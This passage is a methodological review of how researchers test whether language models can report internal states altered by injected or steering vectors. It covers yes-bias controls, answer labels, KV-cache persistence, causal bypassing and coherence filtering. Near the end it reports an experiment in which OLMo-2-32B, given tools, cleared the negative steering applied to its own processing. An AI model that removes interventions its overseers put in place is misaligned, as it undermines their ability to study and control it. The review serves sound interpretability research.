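The researchers also removed the same directions from the model's activations, rather than from the vector, during the questionnaires. This eliminated the effect of steering, while removing random directions left it intact. The result is harder to interpret because the removal also changed the unsteered model's answers, so it may simply have damaged the model's ability to give numerical answers.

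In an injection experiment, the obvious direction to remove from the concept vector is the difference between the unembedding matrix's rows for "yes" and "no". Removing it would eliminate the vector's direct effect on the choice between those words, apart from the final rescaling. The layers after the injection could still turn the rest of the vector into a preference for "yes", so this edit can supplement new answer labels but not replace them.

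### The option that describes the concept

All of these controls leave one route open when the model has to identify the injected concept from a list. Suppose the experimenter injects a vector for "ocean" and asks: "Which concept did the researcher inject? (A) bread (B) ocean (C) justice." The model could reach the right answer as follows:

1. While reading the options, it represents the word "ocean" next to the letter B.
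2. The injection adds ocean-related content to the activations from which it will produce the answer.
3. Attention heads compare those activations with earlier tokens and give more weight to the ones that match, which are the tokens of option B.
4. Later layers copy the letter beside the matching word.

None of these steps requires the model to detect that anyone altered its state. Moving "ocean" to option A makes the model choose A. Defining "dax" as ocean and "wug" as bread makes it choose "dax". However the options are labeled, the model chooses the one that means ocean, just as it would if it were reporting its state accurately.

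A steered model tends to talk about the concept that steers it, which is how Lederman and Mahowald explain correct naming in free text. The same tendency could lead a model to choose that concept from a list of options. To measure how much the tendency contributes, an experimenter can keep the injection and the options but ask the model only to pick a word. If the injected concept is "ocean" and the model picks "ocean" as often as it did when asked to identify the injection, its correct answers don't show that it knew about the injection.

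*Did I See It or Think It?* reports a comparable baseline for free naming. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random-vector injections. It named the right concept in 3.3% of trials, while steering alone produced the concept's name in 8.7%. Its answers therefore give no evidence of self-knowledge of which concept was injected, although it responded differently to concept vectors than to random ones.

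A question about whether an injection happened is less exposed to this problem, because "a researcher injected a thought" does not describe an ocean. Some concepts are closer in meaning to that option. A vector for "illusions", for example, might make the model more likely to choose the option that mentions a strange thought, whatever its label. Researchers could check whether the concepts with the highest detection rates are also the closest in meaning to the wording of that option.

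### Asking where the injection was

A better control for this bias is to ask a question whose answer is unrelated to the injected concept, such as which of ten sentences received the injection. If it was the third, the correct answer is 3, and there is no reason to expect a vector for "ocean" to favour 3 over 7.

Hahami and colleagues built such a test for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model whose yes/no answers had shown only a general shift. They listed ten short, neutral sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a vector at the tokens of one of them. They wrote the start of the model's answer, up to the word "SENTENCE", and compared the logits of the numbers 1 to 10. They ran the test ten times for each list, injecting the vector at a different sentence each time.

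This rotation serves the same purpose as letter randomisation. A model that always answers 1 is right one time in ten, and so is a model that always answers 7 because of a particular vector. The text also stays the same, so the sentences contain no clue to the answer. Accuracy was 88% with the injection at layer 2 and a strength of 5, compared with 10% by chance. It was 76% at layer 3 at the same strength, and 65% at layer 4 with a strength of 8. For injections at layers 11 to 20, it was at or below chance. Some vectors, including one for "origami" and one for "recursion", gave perfect accuracy at their best settings.

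The 88% is the best result from 77 combinations of layer and strength, but each combination had 500 predictions per concept, so selecting the luckiest combination cannot explain a figure so far above 10%. A more important limitation is that the prompt tells the model that one sentence contains an injection and gives it no way to disagree. The test therefore measures whether the model can locate an injection when told there is one, not whether it would have noticed one unprompted.

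In the strength test, the researchers injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, and the model had to pick the sentence with the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for "1" or "2" would raise accuracy in one half of the trials and lower it in the other. For injections at layer 3, accuracy reached 83% when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6, compared with 50% by chance. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47%.

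To calculate these percentages, Hahami and colleagues first subtracted the logit difference between "1" and "2" that the model had without any injection, then scored a half as correct if the injection moved the difference the right way. A model with a strong bias towards "1" could thus be scored as correct for moving towards "2" even if it would still have answered "1". The 83% shows that the logits carry information about relative strength, but the model may have written the right number less often than that.

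A fixed preference for a number cannot produce either result. *Introspection via localization*, a forum post, uses a similar test with five sentences, and a reader there raised the subtler objection that a vector might make the model write the number of whatever sentence contains it, regardless of the task. *Introspection via localization* replies that each trial places the same vector in each of the five sentences in turn. This addresses the concern that a vector favours one particular number, but it does not rule out the reader's example, because a model that always wrote the number of the sentence containing the vector would be correct every time.

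The attention results make this possibility worth taking seriously. In a version with five sentences, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 and measured how each attention head's focus changed at the last token of the prompt. In every trial, the attention of all 32 heads in the next layer increased most at the injected sentence. In layers 20 to 31, an average of 37% of heads picked out the right sentence, still above the 20% expected by chance. The answer formed more slowly, with accuracy measured by the logit lens rising from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

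They conclude that the model finds the injection with the same general-purpose attention it uses for ordinary text, and that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer. On this account, the model reports the injected sentence's number because that sentence stands out. A control question could test whether the model also needs to be asked about injections, for instance by asking under the same injection which sentence mentions an animal. If the model still names the injected sentence, its answer to the original question was a by-product of attention.

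### Ten tokens and six sets of labels

Zou and colleagues ran the fullest test of labels in an injection experiment. Their models had to choose the altered token's label from ten labels or answer "none", so they could deny an injection, unlike in the test with ten sentences.

They used three kinds of label: the digits 0 to 9, the letters A to J, and the words "one" to "ten". Digits and number words are close to synonyms for this purpose. They tested each kind once in its normal order and once shuffled. In a shuffled list, the first token might be labelled 7 and the second 2. When the labels are in normal order, the model can find the right one either by reading it or by working out the disturbed token's position in the list, but when they are shuffled it has to read the label. The table gives averages over the three kinds of label.

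| Model | Right token, normal order | Right token, shuffled | Correct "none", normal order | Correct "none", shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 50% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 31% | 87% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 53% | 97% | 79% |

In all 18 combinations of model and label setting, the models located the injection far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among the tokens. The lowest score was 27%, for Llama with shuffled number words. A fixed link between a vector and a label, or between a position and a label, cannot explain these scores.

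The wording still had a large effect on the scores. Gemma found the right token in 82% of trials with number words in order and in 39% with the same words shuffled. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose their concepts. They kept the 300 concepts that gave the most accurate answers in earlier trials, and the prompt they report for that screening uses digits in normal order. Concepts that do best with one set of labels will tend to do somewhat worse with another.

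The false-positive rate changed even more. On 30 prompts without an injection, Llama reported one 26 times (87%) when the labels were shuffled digits, but only once when they were letters in normal order. Researchers who used only the letters would have concluded that Llama almost never gives false alarms. Llama may have treated the jumbled list itself as abnormal, or the shuffling may have made the task harder to follow. Either way, the false-positive rate depends on both the model and the labels, so researchers have to measure it again whenever they change the labels.

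The word for no injection was "none" in all six settings, so shuffling the other labels does not control for a vector that makes the model less likely to answer "none". Such a vector would produce more reports of injections, but it would not help the model name the correct token.

Zou and colleagues also left the vector at one token and redirected the position-selecting heads to another. Averaged over the label settings they tested, the second token's label became the most frequent answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker and less consistent in Gemma. The vector and its position stayed the same, so the vector's direct effect on the labels cannot have caused the change.

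The researchers combined head outputs from two runs with injections at different tokens. The models named the token injected in the run that supplied the position-selecting heads' outputs in 38% to 40% of trials, and the token from the other run in 3% to 5%. These figures are averages over all six label settings, although the researchers had chosen the heads using only digits in normal order, so the heads do not depend on one particular set of answer words.

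The last control tests whether a strange word in the list is enough to produce the result. Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten tokens with the name of a concept or a random word from the model's vocabulary, without any injection. The models picked the replaced token in 0.87% to 11.13% of trials, depending on the model and labels, and concept names were not consistently picked more often than random words. Llama had the highest rate, with shuffled digits. It named some token on 87% of unaltered prompts in that setting, so guessing alone would give it about 9%.

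So the models were not just choosing the word that did not belong. But replacing a word is a much milder disturbance than adding the injected vectors, which were three to six times as long as the activations they altered. Still, size alone does not explain the difference, because the models could not locate random vectors of the same length.

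## Can the perturbed model still understand and use the question?

An injection strong enough for a model to detect may also damage its ability to follow the question. A wrong answer could then mean that the model had no access to its state, or only that it misunderstood the question. But if the researcher discards the confused responses, the remaining ones may not show the injection's typical effect.

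Researchers can check comprehension in three ways. They can test general competence by asking an easy question, such as a sum, under the same injection. They can test whether the model still understands the answer labels by having it recite or apply their definitions while perturbed. Or they can grade each response for coherence and set aside the incoherent ones.

### Failure without a lack of information

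A model can carry information about an injection and still fail to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. They also trained a linear probe, a simple external classifier, to read the answer from the model's activations. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

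The early checkpoint failed even though it had the necessary information. A model at that stage of training may be unable to answer any question of this form. Asking it which sentence mentions a dog would show whether the difficulty was specific to injections.

The required answer format can also cause failures. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked models which of two sentences had been perturbed, OLMo-3.1-32B scored below chance when the perturbation was weak because it answered "neither", which was not an option. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, requiring the format "Detection: Yes/No" suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in the larger Qwen3-235B.

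### Easy questions under the same perturbation

Fornasiere and colleagues used easy questions to find the perturbation strengths at which their results could be trusted. They showed a model two short sentences on different topics, perturbed one of them, and asked, for example, which sentence was about animals. Every model answered perfectly at low strengths and worse at high ones. The researchers set the upper limit just below the first strength at which accuracy fell under 95%. The lower limit was the last strength at which the perturbation had no effect on the original task.

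All eight models had a usable range between these limits, but the ranges differed greatly. For added random noise, Mistral-Small-24B's range ended at a standard deviation of 0.004, while Qwen3-32B's began at 0.10. Noise too weak for Qwen to register can therefore be far stronger than Mistral can tolerate.

Scaling each perturbation to the size of the model's activations removes some of this difference, but Rubin and colleagues caution that equal relative size does not guarantee equal disruption, even between checkpoints of one model. Testing what the model can still do measures the disruption more directly.

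The question about animals also controls for a bias toward picking the perturbed sentence. That sentence was the right answer on about half of the trials, so a model that always picked it would have scored only about 50%. Simple sums don't control for a yes-bias, because their answers are numbers and a model with a strong yes-bias can still get every sum right.

An easy yes/no question may not reveal a bias toward "yes", because a bias strong enough to change the model's answer to the detection question may be too weak to change a "no" it is very confident in. The model would then understand both questions, but its reports of injections would come from bias.

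### Reciting and applying the labels

With invented labels such as "dax" and "wug", the researcher also has to check that the perturbed model remembers what each label means. The simplest check is to ask, under the same injection, "Which word means that you detect an injected thought?" A model could pass by copying the word from the definition in the prompt, so a stricter check asks it to apply the definition: "Suppose you had detected an injected thought. Which word would be the correct answer?" The researcher needs to run both checks again with the labels' meanings swapped.

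The result can also be used to correct a detection score. Suppose the model uses the definitions on a share u of trials and guesses between the two words on the rest. If it is right on a share r of the trials where it uses them, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = ur + (1 − u)/2

If the model never makes a mistake on the application check when it uses the definitions, its accuracy a gives u = 2a − 1, where u is the share of trials on which it uses them. An accuracy of 80% on the check means u is 60%, so an observed detection accuracy of 68% corresponds to 80% on the trials where the model used the definitions. This correction assumes that the definitions are equally easy to use in both tasks.

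Familiar words make poor labels because their usual meanings can interfere with the ones assigned in the experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues gave models worked examples of two perturbations, random noise and dropout. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B were worse at learning to tell them apart when the researchers swapped the two names in the examples. A model may therefore do badly with reversed labels even if the perturbation has not affected its comprehension.

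The wording of a question can also confuse a model. In *Introspection or entropy*, injections made one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model much more likely to agree that an injection trial was a control trial. Sridharan suspects that some models were confused by the question because it mentions both a "control trial" and "no injection". A researcher could check this by telling the perturbed model that an injection had taken place and then asking whether the trial was a control trial.

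### Coherent answers as a selected sample

Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials with an injection. Only 20 responses are coherent, and 10 of those say yes. The detection rate is 10% if the researcher counts all the trials, but 50% if the researcher counts only those with coherent responses.

| Rate | Calculation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 20 coherent responses | How often the model says yes when it gives a coherent answer |
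| 10% | 10 of all 100 trials | How often an injection leads to a coherent yes |

Neither figure measures how often the model would have said yes if every response had been coherent. That rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on what the 80 discarded responses would have been. If the injection garbled 80 of the 90 responses that would have been "no" and none of the 10 that would have been "yes", filtering would raise the rate from 10% to 50%. Filtering could raise or lower the rate, because coherence and detection both depend on the vector.

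Filtering out incoherent responses can also bias the comparison with a control question. If 20% of responses to the detection question are coherent but 90% of responses to the control question are, the filtered rates come from different sets of injections. A fairer comparison would use only the combinations of vector, layer and strength that give coherent answers to both questions. Researchers should also report the share of coherent responses beside each rate.

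Lederman and Mahowald had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, sort responses into five categories:

- coherent
- denies having thoughts or being able to introspect
- garbled
- off-topic
- hallucination, meaning that the response mentions things not present in the question

They calculated detection rates from the first two categories. Keeping the blanket denials was cautious, because dropping them would have raised the rates. But the off-topic category includes requests for clarification, which may be a sensible reaction to a strange question.

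They also filtered the injection strengths. A strength had to leave at least 5% of responses coherent at every layer and give a detection rate of at least 25% at the best layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, they tried strengths 3 to 11, and 7 to 10 passed. With 821 concepts, a detection rate at one layer and strength could come from as few as 41 coherent responses. The 25% rule also selects strengths by their detection rates. This is reasonable for studying how detection works, but the resulting rates do not estimate how often Llama detects injections in general.

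The filter probably matters little for Qwen3-235B's highest detection rate, which came from injections at layer 30. Qwen was highly coherent under injections at early and middle layers unless they were very strong. At strength 6, its coherence collapsed when the injections were at layer 80 or later, so the two ways of counting would give very different results there.

The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* counted every trial and scored a response as a success only if it was coherent, claimed detection immediately, and named the right concept. None of 400 injection trials succeeded. At low injection strengths the text was coherent but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths the model named the concept in the middle of nonsense.

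The post tentatively concludes that introspection of this kind depends on Anthropic's training, but its choice of layers could also explain the result. Its experiments injected two concepts at layer 84 of 126, with further tests at layers 70, 90 and 100. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the same Llama model named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent responses when the injection was at layer 30, but in only 0.7% when it was at layer 80. At the lower rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes even if every response were coherent. The post is therefore weak evidence about what Llama can do when concepts are injected at earlier layers.

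Coherence can also affect the results of a study that counts every trial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared Gemma3-27B with and without its refusal direction at injection strength 2, because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths. Removing the direction raised detection by 53 percentage points at that strength. But the original model works best at strength 4, where it detected more than a third of injections in the main experiment. If the two sets of trials are comparable, the gap between the original model at strength 4 and the altered model at strength 2 would be less than 30 points.

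### Setting the strength with arithmetic

A 2026 study of five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families used simple sums to calibrate its injections before testing what the models could report. For each model, concept and layer, the researchers looked for the comprehension threshold, the strongest injection at which the model could still do the sums reliably.

The researchers used binary search to find the highest perturbation strength at which the model still passed. They tested a strength in the middle of a range, then searched the upper half if the model passed and the lower half if it failed, and repeated this until the range was narrow. The method assumes that accuracy never improves as strength rises.

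The researchers then taught the models by example (in-context learning). Each user message in a conversation came with an injection, and the researchers wrote the correct answer as the model's reply. After several examples, the model had to answer for a new injection itself. The layer task was to classify the injection's layer as early, middle or late, and the magnitude task was to classify its strength as low, medium or high.

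With enough examples, all five models beat chance on the layer task, and Qwen3-32B scored perfectly. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B were nearly perfect on the magnitude task and gave sensible answers for strengths not shown in the examples. With very few examples, Gemma-4-31B was the only model that did not score below chance on the layer task. The other four did so because they gave much of their probability to words such as "Sure" and "Please" instead of the labels. If the models had been tested only with very few examples, this failure to follow the format could have been mistaken for a lack of self-knowledge.

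For each task, the researchers chose the strength that gave the best results. The table gives these strengths as multiples of the comprehension threshold. The last two rows are for tasks described below.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3.1-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Doubled sum | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
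| Next amendment | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Three of the models did best on the layer task with injections above the threshold, perhaps because choosing one of three words after many examples is easier than doing a sum. The search also had an upper limit, so some true thresholds may have been higher than the recorded ones. In either case, the threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can understand in another task. The calibration also used single questions, while the later conversations contained many injections, whose effects may add up.

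A model that learns the task from examples has less need to understand the question. It could learn to answer "late" whenever its activations have a certain pattern, without connecting that pattern with depth in the network. It would still be using information about its internal state, but answering "late" would not show that it understood what that information meant.

### Answers that depend on a hidden emotion

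The same study included two gated tasks, in which the model had to change its answer only if it sensed a particular emotion. In one, it had to add two numbers, then double the sum if it sensed the emotion named in the instructions. Some trials had no injection, and others injected a distractor, a vector for a different concept that the model was supposed to ignore.

Suppose the named emotion is anger and the question is 37 + 45. The answer then shows what kind of mistake the model made, if any.

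| Injected concept | Answer 82 | Answer 164 | Any other number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Missed the anger or did not apply the rule | Correct | Failed at the task |
| Bread | Correct | Reacted to the wrong concept | Failed at the task |
| None | Correct | False alarm | Failed at the task |

To answer 164 at the right times, the model has to do the sum, remember the rule and respond to the anger. One answer therefore tests both comprehension and detection. This design also avoids yes-bias, and there is no obvious reason why a vector for anger would make 164 more likely than 82.

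Distractors show whether the model responds to the named emotion or to any injection. If half of the trials have the named emotion, a quarter have a distractor and a quarter have no injection, a model that never doubles the sum would score 50%, and one that doubles it after any injection would score 75%. An overall score of 75% would therefore not show that the model recognised the emotion. Reporting the score for each kind of trial separately avoids this ambiguity.

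Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B did best on the sums. In the second task, the model had to summarise the amendment to the US Constitution with a given number, or the next amendment if it detected the named emotion. If the number was 12 and that emotion had been injected, the correct answer was a summary of the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery. The prompt included a short description of every amendment, so the model did not have to recall them from memory. Only Gemma-4-31B stayed clearly above the baseline.

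Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B did best on this task at an injection strength only a tenth of the comprehension threshold. This may be because they could still summarise the requested amendment under such a weak injection, and summarising it is the correct response on every trial without the named emotion.

Gemma-4-31B did much better with anger, joy, sadness and love than with fear and disgust. The rule was the same for all six emotions, so a general failure to understand it cannot explain the difference. More likely, the model was worse at recognising the vectors for fear and disgust. Even when it answered correctly, it may have treated the emotion as part of the user's message rather than as a change in its own activations, which would have led to the same answers.

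### A tool for removing the steering

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a model would act on an injected state without being asked to report it. They built a vector from passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. Adding the vector steers a model towards positive text, and subtracting it steers towards negative text.

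Researchers steered seven models while the models processed descriptions of one of two invented zones, then switched the steering off and asked which zone the model would continue in. In five of the models, positive steering clearly shifted answers toward the steered zone. When asked which zone to avoid, every model that had shown the effect showed the reverse. A simple attraction to the steered zone's name would have shifted both answers toward that zone, so the models were using the question.

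In a separate check, the models had to repeat an earlier passage word for word. As the steering got stronger, accuracy stayed about the same in five models but fell in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The tool experiment used only OLMo-2-32B. The researchers told the model that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without explaining what it did, and let it write two replies under steering. They then gave it one tool to apply the adjustment, one to clear it from the next reply, and one to write a status note. Over eight further turns, they asked the model how things were going. They did not steer it on the first of these turns, but from the second onward they did unless it intervened.

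| Steering | Turns on which the model removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | about 35% |
| Negative, half strength | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random directions of matched length | about 7% |

Steering in random directions tests whether the model removes any disturbance of the same size. The model removed negative steering about five times as often as random steering, so a general reaction to being disturbed does not explain the result. This comparison is weaker if a random vector of the same length disrupts the model less, which it may. Positive steering is a closer match because it uses the same vector with the opposite sign, and the model rarely removed it.

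The researchers limited the steering strength so that at least 75% of the model's replies avoided obvious faults such as endless repetition. This check measures whether the text is fluent, not whether the model understood the tools. In one published conversation, the model used the tool that applies the adjustment and then described the situation as hypothetical. There was no steering on that turn, so steering cannot have caused the confusion. In another conversation, the model removed the negative steering and denied having any experiences in the same reply.

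Answer bias remains possible even if the model understands the tools. The steering was active while the model chose, and the clearing tool was called "reset_context". Some of the negative passages used to build the vector describe frustrating problems, including a login page that keeps reloading, so the vector could make the word "reset" more likely whatever the tool does. The model's earlier replies under steering could also have influenced its choice, and Berg and Kaiser did not separate this effect from that of the hidden state. Giving the tool an arbitrary name, and adding another "reset" tool that only clears the status notes, would show whether the model chose the tool for its name or its effect.

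## Is the answer produced by the vector itself?

A model steered with a vector for "ocean" may name the ocean as its injected thought without having detected anything. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, treat this as one case of a problem that affects any experiment that changes a model's internal state and then checks whether its report changes to match.

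### Two routes to a correct report

An intervention can make a report correct in two ways. It can change the state, which then changes the report, or it can change the state and the report separately. The report matches the state either way, but in the second case, called causal bypassing, undoing only the change to the state would leave the report the same.

Fine-tuning experiments have the same problem. If a model trained on risky choices describes itself as risk-seeking, it may be reporting its new tendency, or the training may have taught it both to take risks and to describe itself that way. Morris and Plunkett argue that the difference matters for safety, because a report that depends on the model's state is more likely to stay accurate in an unfamiliar situation than a memorised self-description.

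Their remedy is to choose an intervention that could plausibly produce the right report only through the state being reported, which is why they trusted detection more than naming.

A reader's comment, later acknowledged in the post, describes another way a vector might produce a "yes" without the model detecting anything. Steering towards "ocean" may give the model something like a plan to mention the ocean soon. If a researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought, answering "yes" gives it a natural way to bring up the ocean. The commenter compares this to a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. The playwright has the patient say "yes" when the surgeon asks whether he feels anything, because the patient can then describe an aardvark.

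Lindsey's follow-up prompt, which let the model talk about any concept after saying no, makes this explanation less likely. A reply to the comment proposes a stricter test, in which the researcher tells the model that one concept is being injected but injects another. Suppose the injected concept is the ocean and the prompt asks about injected thoughts of bread. If the model says "yes" only because that leads to talking about the ocean, this prompt should push it towards "no".

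### What remains after the vector is gone

Another control is to remove the vector before asking the question. The injection can then affect the answer only through what the model stored while processing the earlier text.

At each token position, every layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream. A later position computes a query and compares it with the earlier keys to decide how much of each value to use. For position t, an attention head computes

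output(t) = Σ a(t, s) · value(s)

summed over the positions s up to t. The weights a(t, s) add up to 1 and are larger where the query and key match better. Later text cannot change earlier keys and values, so the model computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache.

Adding a vector while the model processes the first message changes that message's keys and values in the layers after the injection. The changed keys and values stay in the cache after the experimenter removes the vector, so the model's attention heads still draw on them while it processes the question and answer without steering.

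Removing the vector therefore stops it from acting directly on the answer, but a weaker effect can remain through the values stored at the injected tokens. Ignoring rescaling, the injection changes each stored value by αWv, where W is the matrix that computes the head's values. If the attention weights stay the same, the head's output at the answer shifts by αAWv, where A is the total weight on the injected tokens. That shift may happen to favour "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B only at an earlier sentence, and answers to factual questions still shifted as much as answers about injections. The timing control therefore has to be combined with control questions.

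### Detection in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B

vgel ran this control on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the work. vgel is Theia Pearson-Vogel, the later study's first author, so the two sets of results are stages of one project rather than independent replications. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add the vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model processes the first user message and a fixed reply containing only a pair of brackets.
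2. Keep the resulting cache and remove the vector.
3. Process a second user message, which asks about an injected thought, and the prewritten words "The answer is".
4. Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

The text is identical with and without an injection, and the model writes nothing while steered, so it cannot infer the injection from its own words.

A document that explained how a model can use its earlier states through the cache, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study, raised the average probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives rose by only 0.6 points. In the original experiment, vgel found that meaningless filler of the same length raised "yes" to just 4.2% for the "cat" vector, compared with 53.1% for the explanation. The extra tokens available for injection in a longer text therefore account for little of the effect.

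The explanation does not seem to work by telling the model exactly what to look for. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested 24 prompts and scored each by averaging its hit rate and its rate of correct denials, so chance is 50%. With the explanatory document, a truthful description of the injection scored 70%. A false description, in which the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, scored 84%.

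When a vague prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model scored 68% without any document and 84% with filler. This question is easier to answer correctly without self-knowledge, because a vector for bread may simply make bread salient. The researchers acknowledge that the model could correctly answer "yes" without any information about an intervention.

The best prompt also depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-72B, the explanatory document raised the score from 55% to 89%. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered the score from 75% to 38%, largely because the false-positive rate rose to 97%. These larger models had only three runs per condition, compared with ten for the main model.

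### Questions and noise as controls

Even when the vector is removed before the question is asked, a general push towards "yes" should still appear on other questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used four kinds of other questions. The table gives the largest average change in the probability of "yes" across the six choices of document, under the truthful description.

| Question | Example | Largest change |
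|---|---|---|
| Obvious "no" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 points |
| Obvious "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | Under 0.2 points |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| Common misconception | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Detection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 points |

Answers to the misconception questions sometimes shifted more than answers to the detection question, but not with the explanatory document. These changes can look more similar in percentage points than they are in logits. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is about 4.4 logits, while a rise of 26 points from 37% is about 1.1. Still, the shifts on the misconception questions show that the injection affects some answers unrelated to injections.

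The researchers also replaced each concept vector with Gaussian noise, a random vector of the same length. Across 16 of the prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The largest exception was a vague prompt with a poetic document, where noise raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1.

The noise result rules out the size of the disturbance as the main cause, but it does not answer the playwright objection that the model may say "yes" to lead up to the vector's concept. A random vector has no subject to lead up to, so it should not produce a "yes" even if the objection is right. The detection prompt also included a request to describe the thought after a "yes", so that answer gave the model a chance to mention the concept.

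A different test by vgel is stronger evidence against that objection. vgel injected a concept, removed it, and then wrote the start of the model's reply, which said yes and stopped just before naming the thought. After a cat injection, the probability of the word "cat" at that point peaked at about 0.5% across the layers examined. It should have been much higher if the model had said "yes" because the injection pushed it to talk about cats.

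In another experiment, vgel produced the first part of the cache with a version of the model fine-tuned on insecure code, and interpreted the later shift towards "yes" as detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this more fully and added control questions with no agreed answer. Swapping in the fine-tuned model raised "yes" by an average of 0.8 points on questions about the change and 11.9 points on the control questions, so they no longer count the shift as detection. This also weakens vgel's earlier argument that noise could not explain the fine-tuning result.

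### Information about which concept was injected

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the trace in the cache carries the injected concept. After removing the vector, they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts plus the option "no injection", and asked for the number of the injected one. They shuffled the list five times per trial.

They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injection. With nine equally likely concepts, an observer starts with log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The average number of bits that the model's choice removes is

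I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) P(j) ) ]

summed over injected concepts i and chosen concepts j. The result is zero if the model chooses in the same way whatever the injection. It doesn't depend on correct answers, so a model that always confused "love" with "fear" in both directions would reveal as much as one that got both right.

Under the truthful description, the explanatory document raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Across all 24 prompts, the values ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits. They come from the logit lens near the end of the model, at layer 62 for the main results. The information falls sharply in the last two layers, so these values measure what a researcher can recover from inside the model, which is more than can be recovered from its final answers.

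The 1.05 bits come from very uneven results. The model gave "programming" 99.7% of the probability when that was the injected concept, and "truth" 95.6% when that was, but these two together received an average of about 75% across all injections. "Love" received 38.9% after its own injection and 4.8% on average. "Cats" and "bread" received less than half a percent after theirs. The average probability of the right concept was about 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

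Neither noise nor a simple tendency to produce the injected word can explain this result, because the answer is a digit whose meaning changes with each shuffle. But the model could still match the trace in the cache to an entry in the list without recognising that the concept was injected, as it could with lettered options.

Lederman and Mahowald object that the study shows that the effects of steering persist, but not that the model's introspective mechanism can use them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit in the latest version of the study. They say that the injected representation persists and that later processing reads it to answer the question. They do not claim that the model represents the injected state as one of its own states, and they add that a general anomaly signal plus a persisting concept could produce both results.

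Results are mixed on whether detection and naming share a mechanism. In the 32-billion-parameter model, prompts that improved detection also tended to increase mutual information (correlation 0.68). Neither larger model showed a significant correlation, and in the main model mutual information was highest under prompts where detection was at chance.

### Stopping the injection before the reply

Lederman and Mahowald varied when they injected the vector to separate detection from naming in Qwen3-235B. In one condition they injected it from just before "Trial 1" until the end of the user's message, and in the other they continued injecting it while the model wrote its reply. Unlike in the cache experiments, the vector was still active while the model read the question.

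Stopping the injection before the reply had little effect on detection. The two conditions did not differ significantly at four of the 15 layers tested. At most of the others, continuing the injection through the reply raised detection slightly, while at layer 80 it lowered detection slightly, from 3.6% to 2.4%. The model can therefore report an injection even when the vector is not acting on the reply.

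Mentions of the injected concept followed a different pattern. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection before the reply made no significant difference. From layer 50 onwards, the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection stopped early. The researchers counted the concept word itself here because their automated grader had sometimes accepted wrong answers.

They conclude that the model decides whether it has detected an injection before it decides what the concept was, and that much of the second answer comes from continued steering. The cache probably explains why this depends on the layer. An early injection changes the keys and values in most of the model's layers, so the concept can still influence the reply after steering stops. A late injection changes them in only a few layers, so naming the concept depends more on continued steering.

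Causal bypassing predicts this pattern for naming at later layers. The pattern is less informative about detection, because an injection during the question can leave a bias towards "yes" in the cache. The false claims about hands and the cow suggest that Qwen has such a bias under continuous steering. Repeating those questions with prompt-only steering would show how much of that bias remains.

### Ratings before and after the question

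Researchers cannot remove a state that arises in an ordinary conversation, but they can measure it before and after asking about it. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked small models to rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9. They compared each rating with a probe score, which measures how far the model's activations lie along a direction associated with that state.

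The earlier version of *Don't Ask* took the probe score from the reply before the question. In Llama-3.2-3B, the score's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across the four states. That version concluded that ratings were a viable way to track internal states, but the revised version reaches a much more negative conclusion.

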